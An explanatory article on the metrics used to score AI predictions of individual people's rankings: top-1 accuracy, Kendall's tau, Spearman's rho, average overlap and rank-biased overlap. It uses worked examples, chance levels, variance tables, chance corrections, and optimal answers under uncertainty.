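# Measuring how well an AI reproduces a person's ranking: what top-1 accuracy, Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho and rank-biased overlap show and miss

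## How an AI is scored against one person's ranking

Preference prediction is forecasting how a person will rank a set of options or choose among them. To test an AI on this, researchers usually ask a person to rank a few options, such as chatbot replies, courses of action in an everyday situation, or policy proposals. The AI predicts that ranking from some information about the person, without seeing the answer. The researchers then score how closely the two rankings agree and average the scores over many cases and people. In most recent work the AI is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and its information about the person ranges from a few demographic facts to a written statement of values.

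Developers of personalised assistants often test their methods on simulated users instead of real ones, and some researchers build "synthetic publics" out of language models to forecast survey answers. An agreement score is meant to show whether a simulated user resembles the person it stands for. Several scores are in common use, and two of them can rank the same two AIs in opposite order.

### From two lists to one number

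For example, in *PRISM-X*, a large chatbot experiment, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI replies two years earlier. Each participant talked with four chatbots side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them by preference. Each person completed four such trials, each on a different kind of topic. In one version of the test, the researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the four transcripts from a trial and a profile containing the participant's demographics, their own statement of how an AI should behave, and a description of their values. They then asked GPT-4o to rank the four chatbots as that participant would.

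The person's order is the reference ranking, and the AI's order is the predicted ranking. Kirk and colleagues computed a score from the two orders in each trial and took the mean over 1,855 trials from 497 participants, excluding trials in which a chatbot had malfunctioned. A participant with four usable trials therefore counts four times as much as a participant with one. A middling mean can come from an AI that is roughly right about everybody, or from one that is right about some people and wrong about the rest.

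The order of operations also matters. If the researchers first merged all the human rankings into one collective ranking, did the same with the predicted rankings, and then compared the two, they would learn whether the AI can predict which chatbot people in general prefer. An AI can do that and still be wrong about most individuals. Kirk and colleagues report this collective comparison separately from the individual scores.

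### What the person reports

People do not always give a complete order, and the form of their answer limits what a score can be about.

The simplest ranking to score is a choice between two options. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used the answers of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults, who each chose between two policy proposals in each of 20 pairs. Language models playing these people then chose from the same pairs. With two options, the choice determines the whole ranking, so a model has only one thing to get right in each pair, and the share of matching choices measures it. With more options, the top choice no longer determines the rest of the ranking. In the chatbot experiment, participants began each trial by picking the best of four opening replies, which left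 six possible orders for the other three.

A full ranking gives every option its own place. In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected full rankings from 40 people, who ordered the possible actions in 11 domestic scenarios by how willing they were to choose each. The participants had first rated how important six values, including curiosity, security and fairness, were in their lives, on a scale from 0 to 1. These ratings were the only information the competing AIs had about the person whose rankings they had to predict.

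Few people could put a list of fifty candidates in order, but most could name a top three. This gives a partial ranking, in which the other forty-seven are below the top three in no known order. Researchers can also discard the lower part of a full ranking and compare only the top of the person's list with the top of the AI's.

Finally, a ranking can be derived from ratings. In an experiment in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), 42 people wrote down their opinion on abortion and rated five statements on the subject from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each person's ratings with the scores a language model gave the same statements. Five ratings on a five-point scale give a full ranking only if the person uses each point exactly once; otherwise, some statements are tied.

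A finer scale reduces that problem, but it does not make ratings and rankings interchangeable. Participants in the chatbot experiment rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and also ranked the four chatbots directly. When Kirk and colleagues turned the ratings into a ranking, its top choice matched that of the direct ranking in only 68.8% of trials, even though participants had given both judgments within minutes. An AI that predicted one of them perfectly would still have missed the other fairly often, so its score depends on which one a study uses as its reference.

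### Pairs, ties and chance

Many calculations on rankings start by splitting the list into pairs. The order A B C gives three pairs: A before B, A before C, and B before C. Four options make six pairs, and five make ten. A pair is concordant if the person and the AI put its two options in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. In *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*, Abdi (2007) calculates Kendall's tau, a standard measure, from the number of pairs that differ between the two rankings.

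A tie is a pair of options ranked in the same place. A person may tie two options because they like them equally, because they can't decide, or because the scale is too coarse to express a difference they feel. The data look the same in all three cases. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so a researcher has to decide whether to reward the AI, penalize it or do neither when it ranks one option above the other.

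The chance level is the average score of a random order. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the AI and the person rank the same option first, so its chance level is one divided by the number of options, or 50% with two policy proposals and 25% with four chatbots. A random order of five options matches the person's complete order once in 120 attempts on average. Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, the two standard correlations for rankings, both have a chance level of zero.

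Other measures have a chance level that depends on the length of the list. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) describes a simulation in which a language model judges candidates for a match. It reports the share of options that two top-three lists have in common, for pools of 10 and 50 candidates. The paper warns against comparing the two settings directly, because a random top three shares on average 30% of its members with the reference when there are 10 candidates and 6% when there are 50.

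Beating chance is a modest achievement, because an AI with data only on what most people like, and none on the individual, would usually do it.

### Four predictions of one ranking

This example shows how the measures differ. A person ranks five options, from most to least preferred, as A B C D E. Four AIs predict that ranking, and each makes a different mistake.

| | Predicted order | Mistake | Top-1 |
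|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | B A C D E | top two swapped | 0 |
| Prediction 2 | A B C E D | bottom two swapped | 1 |
| Prediction 3 | A E D C B | favourite right, the rest reversed | 1 |
| Prediction 4 | B C D E A | favourite put last, the rest in order | 0 |

If the options are dishes and an assistant will order one of them for the person, only the first letter of each prediction matters. The assistant would order the person's favourite, A, under predictions 2 and 3, and their second favourite, B, under predictions 1 and 4. For this purpose prediction 3 is perfect, even though it ranks the other four dishes in reverse order. Predictions 1 and 4 are equally good, even though one puts A second and the other puts it last.

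Now suppose the kitchen has run out of A. With A removed from the lists, predictions 1 and 4 match the person's ranking exactly. Prediction 2 still leads to the right dish, but prediction 3 leads to E, the dish the person likes least.

If the assistant shows a shortlist of three and the person chooses from it, predictions 1 and 2 are equally useful, since both lists consist of A, B and C. Prediction 3 gives the favourite, A, and the two worst dishes, so it is better for someone who only wants to find A. Someone who wants several decent dishes to choose from will prefer prediction 4, which gives B, C and D but leaves out the favourite.

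The bottom of the list can matter as well. A committee that has to drop one of five proposals would correctly drop E if it followed prediction 1. It would wrongly drop D if it followed prediction 2, which did well in every other use, and would drop the favourite if it followed prediction 4.

These uses involve three questions that a single number can easily blur: whether the AI found the person's favourite, whether it got the whole order right, and whether it got the top of the order right. Top-1 accuracy answers only the first question. It ignores everything below first place, so it gives predictions 2 and 3 the same score. Tau and rho use every position and treat all positions alike, so they give the same score to predictions 1 and 2, which each contain one swap of neighbours. A top-weighted measure penalises errors near the top more than errors near the bottom, so it gives prediction 2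 a higher score than prediction 1.

Scores with similar names can measure different things. In the chatbot experiment, "top-3" accuracy is the share of trials in which the AI puts the first three chatbots in exactly the right order. There are only four chatbots, so this also fixes the fourth, and the score tests the whole ranking. The top-three score in *From Preference to Reciprocity* counts the members that two lists share and ignores their order. The shortlists from predictions 1 and 2 are both perfect by that measure, but prediction 1 fails under the chatbot experiment's stricter definition.

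### Where the measures came from

The main measures were all developed for purposes other than grading an AI. Spearman's rho goes back to a 1904 paper by Charles Spearman. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, explains that the paper considered the advantages of applying the ordinary correlation coefficient to ranks instead of raw data, including that a few extreme values then distort the result less. Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, proposed a second coefficient, tau, for comparing two rankings of the same objects. Kendall also worked out the values tau takes when a given ranking is compared with all possible rankings, so that users could judge whether an observed agreement might be due to chance.

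The overlap measures are much newer and come from research on web search, where two search engines return long lists that share only some pages and few users read far down. Average overlap, which Luo and colleagues call Order-Sensitive Similarity, compares the top place of both lists, then the top two, and so on down. It calculates the share of options in common at each depth and averages these shares. Rank-biased overlap is similar but gives deeper positions less and less weight.

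Many papers now report several measures together. Luo and colleagues report both average overlap and top-1 accuracy, reasoning that in some real situations only the first action matters. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, report seven measures: rho, tau, the share of correctly ordered pairs, top-1 accuracy, the share of completely correct rankings, and two averages of how far the options are from their correct positions. They train language models to order five candidate answers to a prompt. Because the reference ranking comes from a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge, the results don't show how well an AI can know a person, but they do show how the measures behave on identical data.

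Haldar and colleagues compared four training methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model. The method with the best top-1 accuracy, 30.46%, had the lowest rho, 0.453. The method with the highest rho, 0.486, had the lowest top-1 accuracy, 28.40%, below the 29.27% the model scored before any of this training. This second method therefore looks like the biggest improvement if only rho is reported, but slightly harmful if only top-1 accuracy is.

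The reversal is small. The methods differ by two points of top-1 accuracy, or about eight of the 369 test prompts. The published standard errors cover only the variation between repeated training runs. With a smaller model from the same family, the conflict nearly disappears, and one method leads on six of the seven measures.

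## What the mathematics says about top-1 accuracy, Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Haldar and colleagues found a small conflict between rho and top-1 accuracy. The formulas show that such conflicts can be much larger, and what causes them. This analysis uses no data on people, so its results hold for any AI and any set of options, as long as neither ranking contains ties.

### Definitions

For a single ranking, top-1 accuracy is either 1 or 0. Exact match is also either 1 or 0, but it requires the entire order to be right, as the "top-3" score in the chatbot experiment does. A random order of four options has a 1 in 24 chance of being an exact match.

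Kendall's tau counts pairs. A list of n options contains n(n − 1)/2 of them, and without ties each pair is either concordant or discordant:

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and opposite rankings a tau of −1. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the AI puts in the right order, is the same measure on another scale:

pairwise accuracy = (tau + 1) / 2

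In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) derive this relation while studying whether small language models can predict the ranking of large ones. They report pairwise accuracy because it is easier to interpret than tau. A tau of 0.3, for example, means that 65% of pairs are in the right order. Reporting both tau and pairwise accuracy, as Haldar and colleagues do, provides no more evidence than reporting either one.

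Spearman's rho works with positions. For each option, take the difference d between its place in the person's ranking and its place in the prediction, square it, and add up the squares:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

While rho correlates positions, tau correlates two lists of ones and zeros that record, for every pair, which option comes first, as Abdi explains.

### The four predictions, scored

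Here are the four predictions from the earlier example, scored against the person's ranking A B C D E.

| | Predicted order | Top-1 | Exact match | Discordant pairs | Tau | Sum of d² | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | B A C D E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Prediction 2 | A B C E D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Prediction 3 | A E D C B | 1 | 0 | 6 | −0.2 | 20 | 0 |
| Prediction 4 | B C D E A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 20 | 0 |

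In prediction 4, the four pairs that include A are discordant and the other six are concordant, so tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. A is four places from its correct position and each of the other options is one place away. The squared distances add up to 16 + 4 = 20, so rho is 1 − 120/120 = 0.

Predictions 1 and 2 have identical scores because tau and rho treat errors at the top and bottom of a list alike. If both lists are read from the bottom up, every concordant pair stays concordant and every difference in position keeps its size. Any error at the top therefore has a mirror image at the bottom with exactly the same tau and rho. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz, in *On Minimizing the Position Error in Label Ranking*, give this as a reason to look for other measures when the aim is to find one correct option. Their measure, the position error, is the place of the correct option in the predicted list.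 If the person's favourite is the correct option, predictions 1 to 4 have position errors of 2, 1, 1 and 5. Unlike top-1 accuracy, the position error distinguishes placing the favourite second from placing it last.

Prediction 3 ranks the favourite first but has a tau of −0.2, worse than chance, while prediction 4 ranks the favourite last and has a tau of 0.2. Prediction 4 scores higher because placing A correctly makes four pairs concordant, while ordering B, C, D and E correctly makes six. The two scores differ only in sign because prediction 4 is prediction 3 reversed, and reversing one of the two lists flips the sign of both tau and rho.

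The favourite has less effect on tau and rho as the list gets longer. One prediction might find the favourite but reverse everything else, while another puts the favourite last but keeps everything else in order. With four options, both have a tau of 0, and the first has the higher rho. With five, they have the same rho. With six or more, the second has the higher tau and rho. On a list of ten, an AI that finds the favourite but reverses everything else has a tau of −0.6, while one that misses the favourite only by swapping the top two has a tau of 0.96.

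Tau is still useful, because it measures how well an assistant would choose for the person if only two of the five options, picked at random, were available. The assistant would choose correctly 60% of the time with prediction 4 and 40% of the time with prediction 3. Choosing the person's favourite dish from a full menu is a quite different task.

### Why rho penalises long displacements

Both coefficients can be written in terms of discordant pairs. Tau counts each one once. Rho weights each one by the distance between its two options in the ranking, so that a reversal of first and fifth place counts four times as much as a reversal of neighbours. Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig (2015), in *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho*, prove this for continuous quantities. For a list of n options, the equivalent formula is:

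rho = 1 − 12 × (sum of distances over the discordant pairs) / (n(n² − 1))

Prediction 4 has four discordant pairs, with distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and prediction 3 has six, with distances of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Both sets of distances add up to 10, so the two predictions have the same rho. Their taus differ because tau depends on the number of discordant pairs.

The next table moves the favourite, A, further and further down while keeping the rest in order.

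| Predicted order | Place of A | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 1st | 1 | 1 |
| B A C D E | 2nd | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B C A D E | 3rd | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B C D A E | 4th | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B C D E A | 5th | 0.2 | 0 |

If the AI moves the favourite down a list of five and keeps the other items in order, each step lowers tau by 0.2. The first step lowers rho by 0.1, the second by 0.2, the third by 0.3 and the fourth by 0.4. Rho therefore falls less than tau for a small slip but more for a large one. On a list of ten, rho is lower than tau when the favourite is ranked eighth or below.

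Several small errors have the opposite effect. The order C B A E D has four discordant pairs, as many as prediction 4, so its tau is also 0.2. But most of those pairs are neighbours, so the distances within the pairs add up to only 5, and rho is 0.5 instead of 0.

The extra weight rho gives to reversing options far apart in the list is sensible if the person's liking for those options also differs more, because reversing them is then a worse error. But if the person likes one option and is nearly indifferent among the other four, the distance between second and fifth place means very little.

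### How far the two can part

Two inequalities from the 1950s limit how much tau and rho can differ. Schreyer and colleagues attribute the first to Daniels, in 1950, and the second to Durbin and Stuart, in 1951:

−1 ≤ 3 tau − 2 rho ≤ 1

(1 + tau)²/2 − 1 ≤ rho ≤ 1 − (1 − tau)²/2

Schreyer and colleagues show that the second inequality is slightly looser than necessary almost everywhere, and they work out exactly which pairs of values the two coefficients can take when the quantities are continuous. The older limits also hold for finite lists without ties and for averages over many trials, so a reader can apply them to published means.

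| Tau | Lowest possible rho | Highest possible rho |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | −0.05 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

A high tau therefore guarantees a fairly high rho, but a tau of 0.3 guarantees almost nothing about rho. Short lists cannot reach the extremes that these limits allow. With five options and a tau of 0.2, the limits allow any rho from −0.2 to 0.68, but the possible orders only give values from 0 (prediction 4) to 0.5 (C B A E D).

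The extremes are also rare. Across all 120 orders of five options, the correlation between tau and rho is 0.98. If two AIs have clearly different tau scores, their rho scores will usually fall in the same order, unless one AI makes a few huge misplacements and the other makes many small ones. When a paper reports both coefficients and they agree, the second adds little. Neither is a good check on top-1 accuracy, since an AI can miss every favourite and still score well on both.

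### One ranking is a noisy measurement

With four options, tau can take only seven values: −1, −0.67, −0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Rho can take eleven. Random rankings score 0 on average, but a single one often scores far from 0. Of the 24 possible orders of four options, nine have a tau of 0.33 or more, so a random ranking scores at least that high 37.5% of the time.

Statisticians usually express this scatter as the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. For random rankings of n options, the variance of tau is 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)). The variance of rho is 1/(n − 1), a result that MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, credits to the statistician known as Student.

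| Options | Pairs | Standard deviation of tau | Standard deviation of rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Six independent coin tosses, scored in the same way, would have a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 0.49 for the six pairs. The pairs carry less information than the tosses because they depend on one another. For example, an AI that puts A before B and B before C must also put A before C.

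The table also shows why comparing a tau from one paper with a rho from another can mislead. With five options, a tau of 0.4 and a rho of 0.49 are the same number of standard deviations above chance. An AI scored with rho will therefore tend to look a little better than an equally good AI scored with tau.

This matters most when researchers want to draw conclusions about one person. Averaging over a participant's four trials in the chatbot experiment halves the standard deviation of tau, to about 0.25. Even so, an AI guessing at random would reach an average tau of 0.33 or more for about 12% of participants, or about 60 people out of 500, and −0.33 or less for just as many. Top-1 accuracy is no better, since a random guesser would name at least two of the four favourites correctly for 26% of participants.

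So a researcher who sorts participants by their average score will always find some whom the AI seems to predict well and some whom it seems to predict badly, even if it is guessing at random. To show that the AI really does predict some people better than others, the researcher has to show that the averages vary more than chance would produce, or that the AI scores well on the same people again in new trials. With random guessing, the standard deviation of one person's average falls to 0.1 after about 24 trials of four options. Longer lists also help. A single ranking of ten options is about as precise as four rankings of four, though it is more demanding for the person. How much a skilled AI's scores vary depends on the errors it makes, and any inconsistency in the person's answers adds to the variation.

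Averages over a whole study are much more precise. If the 1,855 trials of the chatbot experiment were independent, random guessing would produce a mean tau within about 0.02 of zero 95% of the time. A study of that size can establish that an AI does slightly better than chance on average, even if its score for each participant is almost uninformative.

### What an uncertain AI should answer

The choice of measure affects both the score a ranking gets and which ranking an AI should give. An AI rarely knows a person's order for certain. At best it has probabilities, and it has to turn them into one list.

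Suppose an AI predicts how a person will rank three policy proposals, A, B and C. From the person's profile, it assigns probability 0.4 to the ranking A B C, 0.3 to B C A, and 0.3 to C B A. If a hundred people with the same profile matched these probabilities, 40 would put A first and 60 would put it last. The table gives the expected score of each possible answer, which is its average score over those hundred people.

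| Answer | Top-1 accuracy | Exact match | Expected tau | Expected rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.05 |
| A C B | 0.40 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| B A C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| B C A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| C A B | 0.30 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| C B A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 |

The best answer for top-1 accuracy puts A first, while the best answer for both tau and rho is B C A, which puts A last. Both answers follow from the same beliefs about the person. If one AI gave the first answer and another gave the second, the first AI would appear better at finding favourites and the second better at predicting rankings, even though both had the same information.

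The best ranking for the AI to give depends on the measure. To maximise expected top-1 accuracy, it should put the most probable favourite first, and the order of the rest doesn't matter. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz prove that sorting all the options by their probability of being the correct one also minimises the expected position error. To maximise the chance of an exact match, the AI should give the most probable complete ranking.

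For tau, it gives the ranking with the least expected disagreement over pairs. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, use the fact that expected tau is a sum of contributions from each pair, and each pair contributes most when the answer puts it in its more probable order. In the example, B comes before A with probability 0.6, C before A with probability 0.6, and B before C with probability 0.7. The ranking B C A satisfies all three of these orders.

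The probable orders of different pairs can conflict. If the rankings A B C, B C A and C A B are equally probable, then A probably precedes B, B probably precedes C, and C probably precedes A. No ranking can respect all three, so the AI has to go against at least one. The best compromise, which *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) calls a Kemeny median, is computationally hard to find for long lists, but with four options a program can try all 24 orders. The best ranking is unique when the probable orders don't form a cycle and no pair is evenly split, as *A Multiclass Classification Approach to Label Ranking* (2020) notes for programs that predict a user's ranking from a profile.

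For rho, the AI sorts the options by their expected rank. Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues prove in *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences* that this minimises the expected sum of squared differences in position. In the example, the expected rank of A is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, that of B is 1.7 and that of C is 2.1, so the order is again B C A. In voting, this rule is called the Borda count, which gives each candidate points for its place on every ballot and ranks the candidates by their totals.

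The ranking with the highest expected tau can also differ from the one with the highest expected rho. Say an AI assigns probability 0.6 to the ranking A B C and 0.4 to B C A. A probably precedes both B and C, and B certainly precedes C, so the best answer for tau is A B C. But A has an expected rank of 1.8 and B has one of 1.6, so the best answer for rho is B A C, which avoids the heavy penalty for putting A first when it belongs last. Since the AI gives B A C no chance of being the person's ranking, it expects that answer to score zero on exact match. Hüllermeier and colleagues point out that, in general, an option can be more likely than not to precede each of the others and still not come first under the rule for rho.

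These conflicts arise only under a particular kind of uncertainty. The Mallows model, a standard statistical model of rankings, has one central order, and other orders are less probable the more pairs they reverse. If an AI's beliefs fit this model, the central order is the best answer whichever measure is used. The measures can conflict when the beliefs have several peaks, for example because people with the same profile tend to either love or hate an option. An AI optimised for tau will place such an option according to how most of these people compare it with each alternative, even if it is the most common favourite.

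A related problem arises among people, because rewarding agreement can lead them to suppress a judgment they expect to be in the minority. Chen and colleagues propose paying evaluators, such as reviewers of conference papers, by how well their rankings agree with those of their peers, measured by tau. They prove that honest ranking is an evaluator's best strategy when the other evaluators are honest too and the evaluators' judgments meet certain conditions, which the Mallows model satisfies.

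Asking an AI to rank options as a given person would leaves open which of these answers it should give. A low top-1 score may therefore mean that the AI has the wrong beliefs about the person, or that it has the right beliefs and reported a safe compromise. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking for the favourite and the full ranking separately, or by asking for probabilities. Probabilities for each pair of options would be enough to work out the best answer for tau and rho, but not for top-1 accuracy. An AI that thinks A B C and C B A are equally likely gives every pair a probability of one half, and so does an AI that thinks B A C and C A B are equally likely. Yet the first is sure that B is not the favourite, and the second is sure that A is not.

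### Which errors occur, and which matter

The four predictions of A B C D E were chosen to make the measures disagree. To find out how often a real AI produces anything like prediction 3 or prediction 4, we would have to score its predictions against real people's rankings. Tau and rho will lead to nearly the same conclusions if most of its errors are swaps of neighbours, but they may not if it often misjudges polarising options.

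The formulas also can't measure how much an error matters to the person. Suppose someone gives four chatbots 95, 94, 20 and 10 points out of 100. A prediction that swaps the first two would hardly bother them, but one that swaps the second and third would put a chatbot they dislike ahead of one they like very much. Both predictions have a tau of 0.67 and a rho of 0.8, because a ranking records only the order of the chatbots, not the 74-point gap between the second and third.

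## What the mathematics says about measures that favour the top of the list

Tau and rho give the same score to the top swap in prediction 1 and the bottom swap in prediction 2, but several other measures score them differently. Researchers developed most of these measures for long lists. On lists of four or five options, some give high scores to bad predictions, so a reader needs to know what a random ranking would score.

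### Average overlap

Average overlap is the mean share of options that the two lists have in common, taken over every depth d from the first place to the last:

average overlap = (1/n) × sum over all depths d of (options shared by the two top-d lists) / d

The table shows the calculation for the four predictions of A B C D E and for the complete reversal, E D C B A.

| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Average overlap |
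|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 (B A C D E) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Prediction 2 (A B C E D) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Prediction 3 (A E D C B) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Prediction 4 (B C D E A) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Reversal (E D C B A) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.42 |

Swapping the top two options removes all the overlap at depth 1, while swapping the bottom two removes only a quarter of the overlap at depth 4. Prediction 3, which puts the favourite first but reverses the rest, scores higher than prediction 4 on this measure but lower on tau.

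The right-hand side of the table is less informative. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* that two rankings of the same items always overlap completely at the last depth. At depth 4, two lists of five options must share at least three of their four members. Even the complete reversal therefore has an average overlap of 0.42, the lowest possible with five options.

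The chance level is higher still. In a random ranking, each of the person's top d options has a probability of d/n of landing in the predicted top d. The expected overlap at depth d is therefore d/n, and the mean of 1/n, 2/n and so on up to n/n is:

chance level of average overlap = (n + 1) / (2n)

A random ranking of five options has an expected average overlap of 0.60, so prediction 4 is slightly worse than a random guess. The chance level is 0.75 for two options and stays above 0.5 however long the list is. If a study with five options reports an average overlap of 0.70, under that name or as Order-Sensitive Similarity, its AI is only a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score.

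### What rank-biased overlap was built for

Tau and rho require every item to have a place in both rankings, so they can't compare the results of two search engines. In *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) wanted a measure that compares lists with only some items in common and gives more weight to high places. It also had to provide lower and upper limits on the score that can only move closer together as the researcher looks further down the lists. No existing measure did all of this, so they proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO).

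The measure rests on an imaginary reader who compares two lists from the top. After each depth the reader goes on to the next with probability p and stops with probability 1 − p. RBO is the overlap this reader can expect at the stopping point. The probability of stopping at depth d is (1 − p) × p^(d−1), which gives the formula:

RBO = (1 − p) × sum over all depths d of p^(d−1) × (overlap at depth d)

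The reader stops at depth 1/(1 − p) on average. For search results, Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, set p to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, which correspond to average depths of 5, 10 and 20 documents. As p approaches 0, only the first place counts and RBO becomes top-1 accuracy. *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) describes the weights at p = 1 as flat but meaningless. RBO sums over infinitely many depths, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to one.

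Real lists end, so something has to stand in for the unseen depths. The lower limit assumes that the unseen parts of the lists have nothing in common, and the upper limit that they have as much in common as possible. Between the two lies the extrapolated score, which according to Corsi and Urbano is the one researchers typically report. It assumes that the overlap at the last visible depth continues forever. Dragnev, in *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings*, gives the formula for two lists of equal length k:

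extrapolated RBO = p^k × (overlap at depth k) + (1 − p) × sum from d = 1 to k of p^(d−1) × (overlap at depth d)

On long lists, researchers can treat zero as roughly the chance level, because random rankings hardly overlap near the top. Anders and colleagues compared two ways of ranking 100,000 training documents by their relevance to a language model's answers. For one model, OLMo2-1B, the two rankings shared 11% of their top hundred documents, while two random rankings would share 0.1%. Dragnev simulated random rankings of the same thousand items and, for p = 0.9, found an average RBO of 0.01 once the first hundred places were known.

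### What happens with five options

With p = 0.9, the first five depths have weights of 10%, 9%, 8.1%, 7.3% and 6.6%, which add up to only 41%. The other 59% belongs to depths beyond five, which don't exist when a person has ranked five options. Extrapolation fills them with the overlap at depth 5, which is always 1. Whatever order it predicts, an AI therefore gets 59% of the maximum score from extrapolation, another 6.6% from depth 5 itself, and a few points more from the options that the two rankings must share at depths 3 and 4.

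| | Average overlap | RBO, p = 0.5 | RBO, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Prediction 2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Prediction 3 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Prediction 4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Reversal | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Random ranking, on average | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.82 |

An AI that got everybody's preferences exactly backwards would score 0.74 on rank-biased overlap (RBO), which looks fairly good to anyone used to correlations. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, explains why RBO allows this. A correlation must give its lowest possible value, usually −1, when a list is compared with its reverse. This condition cannot be stated for RBO because RBO is defined on infinite lists, which have no last item from which to start the reversed list.

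The chance level of extrapolated RBO for two complete rankings of n options has a simple form. The expected overlap at depth d is d/n up to the end of the list and 1 after that. Weighting these values by the reader's stopping probabilities gives the mean of the first n powers of p, starting with 1:

chance level of extrapolated RBO = (1 + p + p² + … + p^(n−1)) / n

| Options | Average overlap | RBO, p = 0.5 | RBO, p = 0.9 |
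|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

A rank-biased overlap (RBO) of 0.65 would be excellent for a list of fifty items, no better than chance for a list of ten, and worse than a complete reversal for a list of five.

### Repairs

The simplest repair is to subtract the chance level and divide by the most that could be gained over it:

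corrected score = (score − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

A random ranking then gets 0 on average and a perfect one gets 1, as with tau. The Jaccard index, another overlap score, divides the number of options two top-k lists share by the number of distinct options across both lists. Correcting it for chance requires its expected value for random rankings, which *Fuzzy Jaccard Index* (2020) describes. With n options to rank, this value is about k/(2n − k), or 0.18 for the top three of ten.

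After correction for chance, the four predictions have average overlaps of 0.50, 0.88, 0.29 and −0.04, and RBOs at p = 0.9 of 0.45, 0.90, 0.35 and −0.05. The two measures looked very different before the correction mostly because every prediction automatically gets 59% under RBO. On a list of five, RBO with p = 0.9 is roughly average overlap plus a constant.

Another fix rescales the measure so that the lowest possible score becomes 0 and the highest 1. A complete reversal then scores 0, but a random ranking of five options scores 0.31 on average under both average overlap and RBO at p = 0.9. A reader who assumes that 0 means chance-level agreement would still be misled.

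Kriebel (2024), in *On Rank-Biased Overlap with Finite and Conjoint Domains*, instead stops the sum at depth n, the end of the list, and replaces the factor 1 − p with (1 − p)/(1 − p^n) so that the remaining weights add up to one. For five options and p = 0.9, this lowers the score for a reversed ranking from 0.74 to 0.36 and the chance level from 0.82 to 0.56. As p approaches 1, this finite version becomes average overlap, whereas ordinary extrapolated RBO gives a score of 1 to any two complete rankings of the same options.

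Choosing a smaller p helps too, because the share of the weight beyond a list of n options is p^n. For five options, that is 59% at p = 0.9, 33% at 0.8 and 3% at 0.5. But the choice of p can also change which prediction scores higher. Prediction 1 beats prediction 3 at p = 0.9, but prediction 3 is far ahead at p = 0.5, and the order switches at a p of about 0.82. No correction for chance can undo this, because a correction moves both scores along the same scale. A researcher who picks p after seeing the results can therefore sometimes choose which prediction scores higher. A study should choose p in advance to fit the length of the list, and report it.

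A study that reports RBO should also say which version it used. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) describes software that reports the lower and upper limits instead of the extrapolated score. The software treats every list as the beginning of a much longer one. If an AI predicted a person's ranking of five options perfectly, the lower limit at p = 0.9 would therefore be 0.67, which is less than the extrapolated score for a complete reversal.

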